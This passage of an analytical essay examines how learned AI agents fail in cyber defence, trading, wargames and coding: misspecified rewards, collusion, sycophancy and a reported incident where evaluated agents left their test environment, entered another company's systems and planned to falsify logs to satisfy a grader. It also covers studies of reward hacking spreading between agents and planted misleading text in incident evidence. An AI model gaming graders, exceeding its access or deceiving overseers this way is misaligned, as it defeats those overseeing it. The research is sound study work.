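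The claim that combat, cyber operations and trading reach deployment first is false in its strongest form, which compares them with all other uses of AI. Chatbots reached unsupervised everyday use while learned combat agents were still in trials. The trading system LOXM came before ChatGPT, but recommendation systems were already choosing what people saw on social media and video sites, with nobody approving each choice. Their developers trained them on clicks and viewing time, which were easy to count, without waiting for people to agree on what was worth watching.

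A second version of the claim compares only simulation-trained agents with one another. It is right about trading and wrong about the other two domains. Agents were filling share orders early, but balloon navigation and walking reached routine use before air combat or network defence by narrow policies. Game-playing programs came even earlier, and backgammon programs with neural networks trained by self-play were on sale in the 1990s. Backgammon can be simulated perfectly, and a bad move does no harm. The first two premises, a clear score and easy access to practice, predict the early arrival of games well, but they give no reason to expect a dogfighting agent before a walking robot.

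The third, more modest version holds that within each domain, simulation-trained agents first take over narrow sub-tasks that are scored in a way the operator already accepts. LOXM filled orders but didn't pick shares. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft, while the pilot decided whether to fire. Outside the three domains, Loon's agent similarly chose a balloon's altitude, while people decided where the balloon should provide service. This version fits the evidence best, although agents for network defence also have narrow sub-tasks and are still in test networks.

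The claim that these agents are deployed first in narrow sub-tasks risks being true by definition, because anyone can describe a deployed agent's job as a narrow sub-task after the event. It is a prediction only if the sub-task and its score are named beforehand. For air combat, the prediction would be that agents are routinely used to manoeuvre before they are routinely used to choose targets. This applies only to agents trained in simulation, since rule-based missile defences have long been able to choose targets without approval.

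### Rivalry or a good simulator?

Rivalry is not the main cause of deployment for simulation-trained agents, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Loon's agent went into service although nobody was trying to defeat its balloons. Dogfighting agents have not overtaken walking robots, even though the United States and its rivals have strong reasons to want dogfighting agents and the simulators have been good enough for rapid progress since 2020.

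Rivalry seems to lower the standard that operators demand. The intruders in the campaign disclosed in November 2025, for example, tolerated a model that overstated its results. Rivalry also brings money, as the Pentagon's budget request shows. But an adaptive opponent makes the agent less reliable, so in combat and network defence rivalry both encourages deployment and hinders it. Commercial competition further complicates the comparison with other domains, because chatbot developers and robot makers also fear falling behind, although their competitors are not trying to make the products fail in use.

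A clear score and a good simulator explain more of the cases, but they don't explain why manoeuvre has stayed in trials, which two other conditions may. In the examples that reached the fourth stage, a single mistake usually did little harm, such as a slightly worse share price, a balloon that drifted or a robot that fell over. The learned policy also generally replaced or improved an older program, as it did for brokers. Loon already had a navigation program and Spot could already walk, so nobody had to give up a human approval step. Driverless taxis met neither condition, and they needed years of trials with a person in the driver's seat.

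This explanation rests on a few public cases, and a secret military programme could contradict it. It suggests watching the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is buying, which may enter service with software that follows mostly human-written rules. Engineers could then replace those rules with learned policies one at a time. Each replacement would look like a software update and would face a new senior review only if officials judged the change large enough.

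## What a clear score leaves out

An operator that gives an agent a narrow task also accepts the task's score and everything the score leaves out. That can be a lot, even when the score is exact, easy to compute and undisputed.

Suppose a company trains an agent to defend 100 machines. The agent earns one point an hour for each machine that is free of intruders. In any hour, an intruder has a 2% chance of taking over each connected machine, and staff clean up before the next hour starts. A disconnected machine can't be taken over, and the agent loses no points for disconnecting it. The agent can expect 98 points an hour if it leaves everything connected, and it gets 100 if it disconnects everything. An agent that maximises this score will cut off the whole network, and nobody in the company will be able to work.

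The designer can add a price, c, for every hour that a machine spends offline. Disconnecting everything then scores

$$100 - 100c$$

When the penalty c is above 0.02, cutting off the network scores less than the 98 points for leaving it connected. At 0.01, the agent still cuts off the network, because doing so scores 99. At 0.05, it leaves the network connected, because cutting it off would score only 95. In general, the agent disconnects a machine whenever the risk to that machine in the next hour is greater than c. At 0.05, it would leave a quiet machine connected but disconnect one with an alert that raised its risk to 10%.

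The right value of c depends on facts that the simulator may not contain. If staff never clean up and intruders keep every machine they take, a connected network averages only 78 clean machines over a day. Cutting everything off for the day then scores better if c is below about 0.22, which is eleven times the earlier threshold. Using a single value of c also gives a spare laptop the same weight as the payroll server on payday.

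Some designers set a limit on disruption instead of deducting points for each disconnected machine. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), a defender loses the game and many points if too much of the network becomes unavailable. In the example, if the limit were 60% availability and disconnection carried no other penalty, the best policy would be to cut off exactly 40 machines, for an expected 98.8 points. The limit prevents a total shutdown, but the agent still gains by disconnecting as many machines as the limit allows.

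### Why the simulator needs users

Simulated users make it possible to penalise lost service according to what people were trying to do. In CAGE Challenge 4, a widely used benchmark for network defence, the defender loses points when its actions stop these users from doing their jobs, according to *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025). Hicks and colleagues warn that without such users, an agent may learn to defend the network successfully while badly disrupting normal traffic.

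*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) describes an experiment close to the 100-machine example. The researchers removed the penalty for when users could not access services, then trained their defenders further. The defenders then blocked traffic between parts of the network four times as often.

Extra rewards can also weaken the effect of an existing penalty. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025), defenders trained with extra hand-made rewards lost only 5% fewer points than a defender that did nothing, while another design lost 69% fewer. The researchers think the extra rewards probably gave too little weight to users' access.

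Even specialists can misread such a score. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) examines KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers usually compare theirs with. The simulator deducts one point each time a defender orders it to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the benchmark's documentation. This penalty accounts for 41.4% of KEEP's losses and about 40 of the 51 points that separate the two defenders, so most of the gap does not reflect a difference in how well they keep intruders out.

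The simulator also deducts points for orders it discards because the agent receiving them is still busy with an earlier one. H-MARL Expert normally avoids giving such orders. When Rice and colleagues turned off this precaution, its score fell by 146 points, more than doubling its losses, even though every action on the simulated network stayed the same.

Designers could try to avoid the problems of hand-set values by using simpler rewards. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared detailed rewards, with values set by hand, against very simple ones. In networks of 2 to 50 machines, some agents gained a point when every machine was clean and lost one when every machine was compromised. Intruders held an average of 2.0 machines against these agents, and 6.2 against agents trained with the detailed rewards. In a more realistic simulator, agents with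 a simple reward also restored machines less often, even though the reward did not penalize restoring.

But the simple reward gave no special weight to the operational server, the most important machine and the attacker's final target in the more realistic simulator. Agents trained on it protected more machines overall than agents trained on the standard rewards, but they let the attacker disrupt that server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03. Neither simulator let agents disconnect a machine. If they could do so without penalty, a reward for keeping every machine clean would encourage them to shut down the network, as in the 100-machine example.

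### Agents that act on misleading evidence

Agents built on general models can also defend too aggressively, even without being trained on a reward of this kind. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four language models on responding to a simulated intrusion. Each had up to 15 steps to search logs, alerts and emails and to contain the attack by isolating a machine, blocking a web domain or resetting an account. The attack continued while the model worked, and some of the evidence contained text planted to mislead it.

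| Model | Average reward | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also acted against innocent machines, domains or accounts. Three of the four models looked at trusted evidence about the target before fewer than half of their containment actions, and the fourth did so before 54%. Planted text that suited the situation misled the models in 15–25% of episodes, while crude attempts rarely worked.

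Claude Sonnet 4.5 made wrong containments in the fewest episodes and received the lowest reward. A correct containment earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5, so containing something raises the expected reward whenever the model is more than one-third sure it is right, ignoring a small penalty for each step. The penalty for wrong containments is also capped, and missing the attack carries no penalty. Barnes warns that a model that tries everything can therefore earn a high reward while failing at the job. An operator who chose a model by its average reward would pick DeepSeek 3.2, which made wrong containments in 26 of its 40 episodes.

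The four models had not trained on this reward, so it can't explain their haste. In a preliminary experiment, Barnes trained a small model on it, and that model still made wrong containments in 70% of episodes. The evidence is limited because there were only 40 episodes per model and no human analysts for comparison, and developers have since released stronger models. But it shows how an agent can find the intruder every time it acts and still be unfit to control containment.

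### Tests that nobody had passed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation left their test environment and entered another company's systems to look for answers. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

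The agents also had no accepted way to give up. Suppose a pass scores 1 point, and failing and admitting defeat both score 0. Any cheat that might work then has a higher expected score than stopping. A designer could give 0.3 points for stopping, but the agent would then abandon every task it thought it had less than a 30% chance of solving. To avoid this, the designer would have to reward stopping only when a task really was impossible, and OpenAI says only that some of the tasks may have no known solution.

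The 93% is a correlation, and agents stuck on unsolved tasks also had more time to look for help. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested experimentally whether models cheat less when they can stop and flag a task for a human. They gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions and told them to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On the harder set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and o3, an older OpenAI model, 49%. When the models could flag a task and stop, the rates fell to 9% and 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less, so this option isn't enough for every model.

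The cheating rate also depended on how the instructions were worded. On a simpler set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time under instructions to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

The July agents' effort didn't raise their scores. Most already had the correct answer through a shortcut. But they had read a public description of the test and believed the grader would also check how they found the answer, so they kept working for days to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include the check.

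Early reports said the agents broke in to steal answers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, read the agents' records and found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. Fortune (2026) describes the break-in as an attempt to cover up the cheating. Both later accounts fit agents that were trying to satisfy a judge but were wrong about what the judge would look at.

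OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents searched increasingly often for hidden files and grading code, and training reinforced the habit. The evaluation also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT instructions and software reduced the model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold.

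### Cheating or misalignment?

Some experts thought "rogue" was the wrong word for these agents. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Woodward thought the agent had simply cheated at its task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. OpenAI calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

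Woodward is right that nobody has found a hostile purpose. In the records Wijk and colleagues examined, agents that planned to falsify their own logs always gave the automated grader as the reason and never mentioned deceiving people.

The rest of the evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents were just pursuing their assigned tasks too aggressively. Agents wrote that the break-in was outside their task and probably unauthorised, but most of them then joined in. A few refused, which shows that the same kind of model could read its instructions differently. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

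Much of the disagreement is about the word "misalignment". An agent can be misaligned without malice, as was the boat-racing agent that circled the same targets, an example OpenAI uses to illustrate its own account. But calling the agents misaligned can draw attention away from the people who set up the test. Stephen Casper, a Harvard policy researcher, told Stokel-Walker that the test seemed poorly contained and poorly monitored, and OpenAI accepts that its safeguards had gaps. Better containment would have protected the other company, but the agents would still have been inclined to fool the grader.

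### A correct score and a wrong goal

Behaviour that continues when it earns nothing can be a sign of goal misgeneralisation, the failure that Langosco and colleagues demonstrated with the coin game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same points, and training on the score did not favour either goal.

Even with the remedy of moving the coin in 2% of training levels, an agent that always ran to the end would have averaged at least 9.8 points across all the levels, compared with 10 for one that always got the coin. A difference that small can still affect training, but a developer who looked only at average scores could easily miss it.

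A network defender could fail in the same way. If every alert in its simulator comes from an intruder, "remove intruders" and "silence alerts" earn the same reward. On a real network, where employees also set off alerts, the second goal leads the agent to shut down innocent machines. The trained policies on Nyberg and colleagues' 37-machine network did much the same, though they could also have misjudged how likely each alert was to be real. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could show the agent an alert with proof that it was false. An agent with the goal of removing intruders would ignore the alert, while one with the goal of silencing alerts would still act.

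The remedies differ as well. The agent that disconnects all 100 machines is doing what its score rewards, so a better score can correct it. The coin-game agent had a correct score and needed more varied training. The July agents may have needed both. Training had rewarded some of their cheating, which is specification gaming, and they may also have learned a broader goal of satisfying graders that persisted when it brought no reward. It isn't clear from OpenAI's account how much each problem contributed.

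### When the measurable goal crowds out the rest

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that omissions like these could add up across a whole society. Trial and error works best on goals with quick, measurable results, and people already find such goals easier to pursue. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. Machine learning widens the gap between measurable goals and other goals because it can try far more strategies than people can.

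Christiano expects that pursuing the measurable goal will help at first, because reported crime and actual crime mostly fall together. As the systems get better, he expects them to find ways to lower reported crime without reducing actual crime, such as discouraging complaints. People will then correct the measure, and the systems will adapt again. Even if no single disaster occurs, people could gradually lose the ability to tell what is going wrong, because they depend on the same kind of systems for their information.

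Christiano's argument applies better to a security agent whose harm is hard to notice than to one that disconnects every machine. A company would hear about the disconnected machines within minutes and change the score. But if an agent interrupted each of 1,000 employees for ten minutes a month, the company would lose about 167 working hours, no employee would have much to complain about, and the security team's report would show fewer intrusions.

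Early military uses show both kinds of omission. The simulator scored Falco's head-on gun attacks without enforcing the safety rules, which was obvious to any pilot who watched. The Pentagon ordered monthly reports on how fast projects deploy, but no similar count of failures. This is closer to what Christiano had in mind, because the reports wouldn't show a slow decline in reliability.

Christiano's argument was a forecast and included no data on how fast people correct bad measures. Rubrics and model graders have since made more goals measurable. This may narrow the gap or give agents more proxies to exploit, depending on whether developers find the flaws in each new measure before their agents do.

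### Flattery came first

Chatbots do loosely defined work, but their best-known alignment failure, telling users what they want to hear, also comes from training on a clear score. Developers train them partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's stated views back to them. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

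On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company began rolling it back three days later. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and believed this had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check.

A flattering chatbot misleads the same people who score it, so they may rate its failures as successes. When a security agent cuts off harmless machines, the people who lose service didn't set its score and have good reason to object. Users noticed the April update because its praise was absurd, but milder flattery is harder to detect, and more ratings from the same users would reinforce it.

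The flattering update reached the public nearly fifteen months before the July 2026 break-in. It is a counterexample to the claim that the first serious failures would come from combat, cyber operations or trading, unless flattery doesn't count as serious, which is hard to argue. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated their son's most harmful thoughts.

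The two failures also happened at opposite ends of the deployment ladder. ChatGPT was in routine use, and nobody approved its replies. The July agents were still at the first stage, taking a test that their developer believed it had sealed off from the internet. Their failure in cyber operations therefore reached a real company before anyone had deployed the main model responsible.

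## Failures that arise between competing agents

Two agents can each do what their owners want and still cause harm together. If the pricing agents at a town's only two petrol stations both learn to keep prices high, both owners make more money and drivers pay more. Testing one agent alone wouldn't reveal this, because the problem depends on how the other agent responds.

### How rivals keep prices high

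A firm that undercuts its rival wins customers today but may start a price war. Suppose two firms set their prices once a day. While both charge a high price, each earns C a day. If one undercuts the other, it earns D that day, but the rival then charges the competitive price forever, and each firm earns only N a day from then on. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm gives to tomorrow's profit compared with today's. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

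$$\frac{C}{1-\delta} \ge D + \frac{\delta N}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to

$$\delta \ge \frac{D-C}{D-N}$$

If D is 15, C is 10 and N is 5, the threshold for δ is 0.5. A patient firm with a δ of 0.8 values the high price at 50 and undercutting at 35, so it keeps the high price. An impatient firm with a δ of 0.2 values the high price at 12.5 and undercutting at 16.25, so it undercuts.

Two firms can keep prices high without making an agreement or even communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. Each firm only needs to see what the other charged and care enough about future profits.

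### Pricing agents that learned to collude

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether learning agents would find such a strategy by themselves. Two agents competed in a simulated market, each choosing from 15 prices and seeing only the prices from the previous round. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the long-run profit expected from each action in each situation. They had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate. Each of the 1,000 runs continued until neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

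The agents gained 70–90% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. With the settings the researchers studied most closely, two agents gained 85%, three gained 64% and four gained 56%. A replication, *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), rewrote the program in another language and also got 70–90%.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the agents might not have learned that undercutting pays. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for a single round. The other agent cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the price cut lost money overall for the agent that made it. The agents had therefore learned a milder version of the threat in the formula, in which the price war is temporary.

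The agents' profit also depended on their patience. In this market, the threshold for δ is about 0.4. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, profit fell to 16% on the same scale, close to what rounding to the nearest available price could produce without collusion.

### Trading agents that hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) looked for the same effect in a simulated financial market. Their agents, which also use Q-learning, are speculators with private information about an asset's value. In every round, they choose how much to buy or sell. Large orders push the price towards the asset's true value, which uses up the speculators' advantage, so the group earns more if each speculator trades cautiously. But each one can earn more for itself by trading more while the others hold back, just as a firm can by undercutting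 its rivals.

The AI speculators learned, without any agreement or communication, to trade less aggressively, and they earned more than they would have under competition. Market prices then reflected less of their information, which harms everyone who relies on those prices.

Dou and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In one, the agents treat an unusual price movement as a sign that somebody has traded too much, and they all respond by trading aggressively for a while. This works when there is little random trading to hide cheating and when enough other investors ignore information about the asset's value.

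The other way involves no threat. An agent tries an aggressive trade, loses money through bad luck and stops trying it, even if it would have been profitable on average. Good luck misleads an agent for less time, because the agent keeps repeating a trade that seems to work and soon learns its true value. If all the agents give up aggressive trades in this way, they all earn more.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion, because collusion means a secret agreement and the researchers say there was none. His objection is strongest for the agents that were merely unlucky. Calvano and colleagues also reserve the word for high prices sustained by a threat of retaliation. But other investors trade at worse prices whatever the behavior is called.

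### Would it happen in a real market?

Agents that need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn may never collude in practice. With middling settings, Calvano and colleagues' agents took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years for a shop that changes its prices every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) makes this a central point of its critique. The published version concludes that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's aims. It also objects that the experiments commit all competitors to the same algorithm.

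Prices in the experiments started to rise long before the agents settled. Financial markets are also much faster, and at one round a second, 850,000 rounds would take about ten days. But Calvano and colleagues caution that their model of shops can't be applied directly to financial markets, where a single firm usually has less power over prices.

Firms could also train their agents in simulation before using them. Collusion learned this way transfers badly at first, but agents relearn it faster than they first learned it. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners, profits at first dropped from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The agents then adapted to each other in less than a tenth of the original training time, though their profits ended up somewhat lower than before.

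There is little evidence from real markets. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, lists only a few studies. In one, Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. This fits the theory, but the researchers had to infer which stations used the software and couldn't see whether it had learned by trial and error. The regulator also cites simulations in which pricing agents built on language models were prone to collude. These agents start with broad knowledge of how businesses compete, so the objection about hundreds of thousands of rounds may not apply to them.

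This kind of collusion is a failure of market rules and usually not of alignment, because the owner wanted profit and got it. The people harmed are customers or other investors. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, and the agents haven't made one. If the owner had told the agent to compete independently and it colluded anyway, that would also be an alignment failure.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

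Fast trading programs can also do harm without learning anything about each other. In the flash crash of 2010, the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index lost more than 5% in under five minutes, and some US shares fell to one cent.

The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two US market regulators, published a joint account that September. They reported that an investment company had started to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. All this trading counted as volume, so the program sold faster.

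A toy version shows how sensitive such a rule is. Let s be the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, V the number that other people trade for their own reasons, and k the number of times that each contract sold by the program changes hands, including the first sale. The program's sales in the next minute are then

$$s_{t+1} = 0.09\,(V + k\,s_t)$$

Suppose V is 10,000. If each buyer keeps the contract, k is 1 and the program settles at about 990 sales a minute. The program settles at about 1,640 if each contract changes hands five times, and at 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. If k is above about 11, sales grow every minute until the order is finished. The program follows the same rule in every case, and only the other traders' behaviour differs.

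The futures exchange's automatic safeguards paused trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling. How much blame the selling program deserves is still disputed. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, saying his fake orders had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders.

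The programs in the crash followed rules that people had written and were not learned agents, so the crash is evidence about feedback between fast systems, not about training in simulation. A learned agent might make such a feedback loop worse, or it might learn to stay out of it, but it could not learn that by practising on replayed prices.

The crash was mainly a failure of market rules, since checks on single orders can't stop a loop of orders that are each acceptable. The company had also specified its program badly by leaving out the price, which is the same kind of error as designing a faulty reward. Regulators responded by introducing trading pauses for individual shares, which work without anyone identifying the program at fault.

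### Language models in simulated crises

Military agents could get into a similar loop if each answers the other's move with a stronger one. Researchers have looked for this by having language models play the leaders of rival countries. In the 2024 games described in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and Reuel), the models chose their countries' actions each day, and a separate model worked out the consequences. Some games started peacefully and others with an invasion or a cyberattack. The models readily escalated and sometimes used nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). All of these models are now long out of date.

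In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 longer games with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers and chose their moves at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

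At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. Opponents backed down in response to nuclear threats only 25% of the time.

The rules of the game explain some of this. Whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded while its opponent stood firm therefore lost territory automatically. The victory conditions didn't count deaths. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, without numbers, but they could follow the territorial balance and referred to it in their reasoning. A model that escalated may have given little weight to the harm of nuclear war, or it may just have been trying to win.

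The games reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, argues that GPT-5.2 may look more willing than Claude to start all-out nuclear war only because it had worse luck with these accidents.

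GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look cautious. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

None of this shows what a deployed military system would do. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, the nuclear policy researchers Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that such games provide data about language models in highly stylised settings but little about how human leaders would act in a crisis. They suspect that the models escalate partly because published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. A deployed system would also have different instructions and a narrower job, and Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

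The behaviour may also be easy to change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes substantially reduced escalation in an earlier wargame without retraining. This is encouraging for a military that wants restraint, but it also shows that the results depend heavily on the set-up.

If an agent in a real crisis escalated against its commander's wishes, for example because its designers had scored it on territory, that would be an alignment failure. If both governments had ordered their agents to match any attack, and the agents obeyed, the failure would lie in the military rules. Both failures could also occur together, if one agent misread its orders while the other followed its own exactly. Payne's games can't distinguish these cases, because the models were playing leaders under pressure in a game that rewarded escalation.

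### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents that work for the same owner can also make each other worse. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems from ImpossibleBench, each with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions were not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

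Working alone, 7% of these agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code, in which an automatic check marked each piece as accepted or rejected. The following results come from several experiments with the same model, so small differences between them mean little:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
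| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The record may influence agents both by suggesting that cheating is allowed and by showing them code that gets past the faulty test. Permission clearly matters. When Vaid told agents working alone only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such statement. But 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing an unlabeled cheat without being told what would be accepted, so the example also has a strong effect of its own.

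In the experiment with the AI reviewer, the reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw the results still cheated. An owner who looked only at the reviewer's success rate would wrongly think the problem was solved.

The habit partly carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

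Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Cheating then rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Models differed greatly in how they responded to cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that in another study an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks.

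Cheating has spread among agents without an experimenter planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents proving mathematical statements and sharing their results in a library. One agent found a flaw that made the checker accept false proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, where other agents found the false ones while looking for good techniques. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents also picked up ideas from one another, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* calls the strength of this influence unclear, because agents that found the shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

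This is a failure of alignment, because the agents broke an explicit instruction from their owner. The team's rules also failed, because forbidden work passed the check and then spread to the whole team through the shared record. The experiments did not involve market or military rules, but trading or cyber agents that share a record of what worked could spread a forbidden shortcut in the same way.

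Timing strongly affected whether honest agents could help. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of its teammates cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% if the check had already accepted the cheat.

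## What early failures teach, and who sees them

A narrow policy does only one kind of work, so a bad habit it learns there, such as exploiting a fault in a dogfighting simulator, can't carry over to other kinds. By contrast, the same general model may repair software, summarise medical notes and advise someone on a divorce, and developers do much of its trial-and-error training on coding and other crisp tasks. If cheating on those tasks makes a model behave worse elsewhere, failures in crisp work are an early sign of trouble in fuzzy work. If it doesn't, those failures are poor evidence of how the model will do fuzzy work.

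### Does cheating at code lead to worse behaviour?

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process, where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also became more willing to sabotage work, deceive people and cooperate with malicious requests.

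CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, highlights two further results. Standard safety training corrected the model on prompts similar to those used in that training but left it misaligned on other tasks. However, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable kept the cheating from turning into general misbehaviour. The suggested reason is that a model learns to be a rule-breaker only when its cheating is against the rules.

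A later experiment casts doubt on that explanation. Another group of researchers trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a varied set of coding tasks with loopholes. The models were given no documents about cheating and found the loopholes themselves. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. Both models then cheated more on some unfamiliar tests, mostly coding ones. But on Anthropic's six tests of wider misalignment they scored about zero, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training. The researchers even told the models during training that cheating was evil, while continuing to reward it. If breaking the rules were what corrupts a model, this should have caused wider misalignment, but it had almost no effect.

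The two experiments differ in their models, documents and task realism, so it is hard to say which difference matters. In AISI's own attempt, open models cheated consistently but became more broadly misaligned only in some runs. The group that found no wider effect thinks its models learned tricks rather than a new character, though it may also have trained them too little. Researchers are less likely to publish null results, so the wider effect may be rarer than the literature suggests.

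### Working for the grader

The evidence is better for a narrower kind of carry-over, in which a model learns to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves exactly like a well-aligned one as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what models believed about each (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

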